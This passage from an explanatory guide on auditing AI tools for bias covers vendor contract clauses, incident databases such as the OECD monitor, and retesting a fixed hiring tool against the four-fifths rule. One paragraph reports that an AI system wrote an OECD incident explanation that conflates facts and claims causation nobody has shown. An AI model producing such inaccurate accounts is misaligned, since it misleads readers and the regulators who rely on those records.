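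Evaluators who work with a vendor's consent need a different protection: a clause that denies the vendor a veto, like the one in the contract between Bommasani and colleagues and pymetrics. The clause has to be in place before anyone knows the results, because a vendor has little reason to sign one after seeing a bad finding. It is reasonable to let the vendor remove confidential information if the contract defines "confidential" narrowly enough to exclude an embarrassing pass rate.

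### Incident databases

A single wrongful match or rejection may look like bad luck until someone notices similar cases elsewhere. Incident databases collect reports of such cases. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and a monitor that finds cases in the news and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

The OECD's entry *Essex Police Suspends Live Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias* (2026) makes the case easy to find alongside others. But an AI system wrote the explanation for classing it as an incident, and that explanation conflates several facts. It describes a bias "against certain ethnic groups" and cites a mistaken intervention as evidence of direct harm, although nobody has shown that the racial gap caused the mistake. Readers should use such an entry to find the original documents rather than rely on its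 account.

These databases also can't show how common bias is. They mostly contain cases that journalists notice, and journalists are more likely to report an arrest than 300 job applications that no recruiter opened. Reports from the organisations themselves would help fill the gap. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, makers will have to tell regulators about serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. It is not yet clear whether this will cover a statistical disparity with no identifiable victim.

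### Retesting after a fix

When a maker announces a fix, the evaluator should repeat the original test on the new version and then test it on fresh cases, in case the maker has tuned the tool to the original ones. The retest should also cover groups and tasks for which the results were satisfactory before, since a change that helps one group can hurt another.

A retest needs to be about as large as the original test. Suppose the maker of the warehouse tool releases version 4.3, and in the first month it passes 100 of 200 white applicants and 23 of 50 Black applicants. The impact ratio has risen from 0.76 to 0.92, which meets the four-fifths rule, and the remaining gap is far from statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 1.28, so the same results could have occurred if the maker had changed nothing. Until more applicants arrive, the company should keep its recruiters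 reading the rejected applications.
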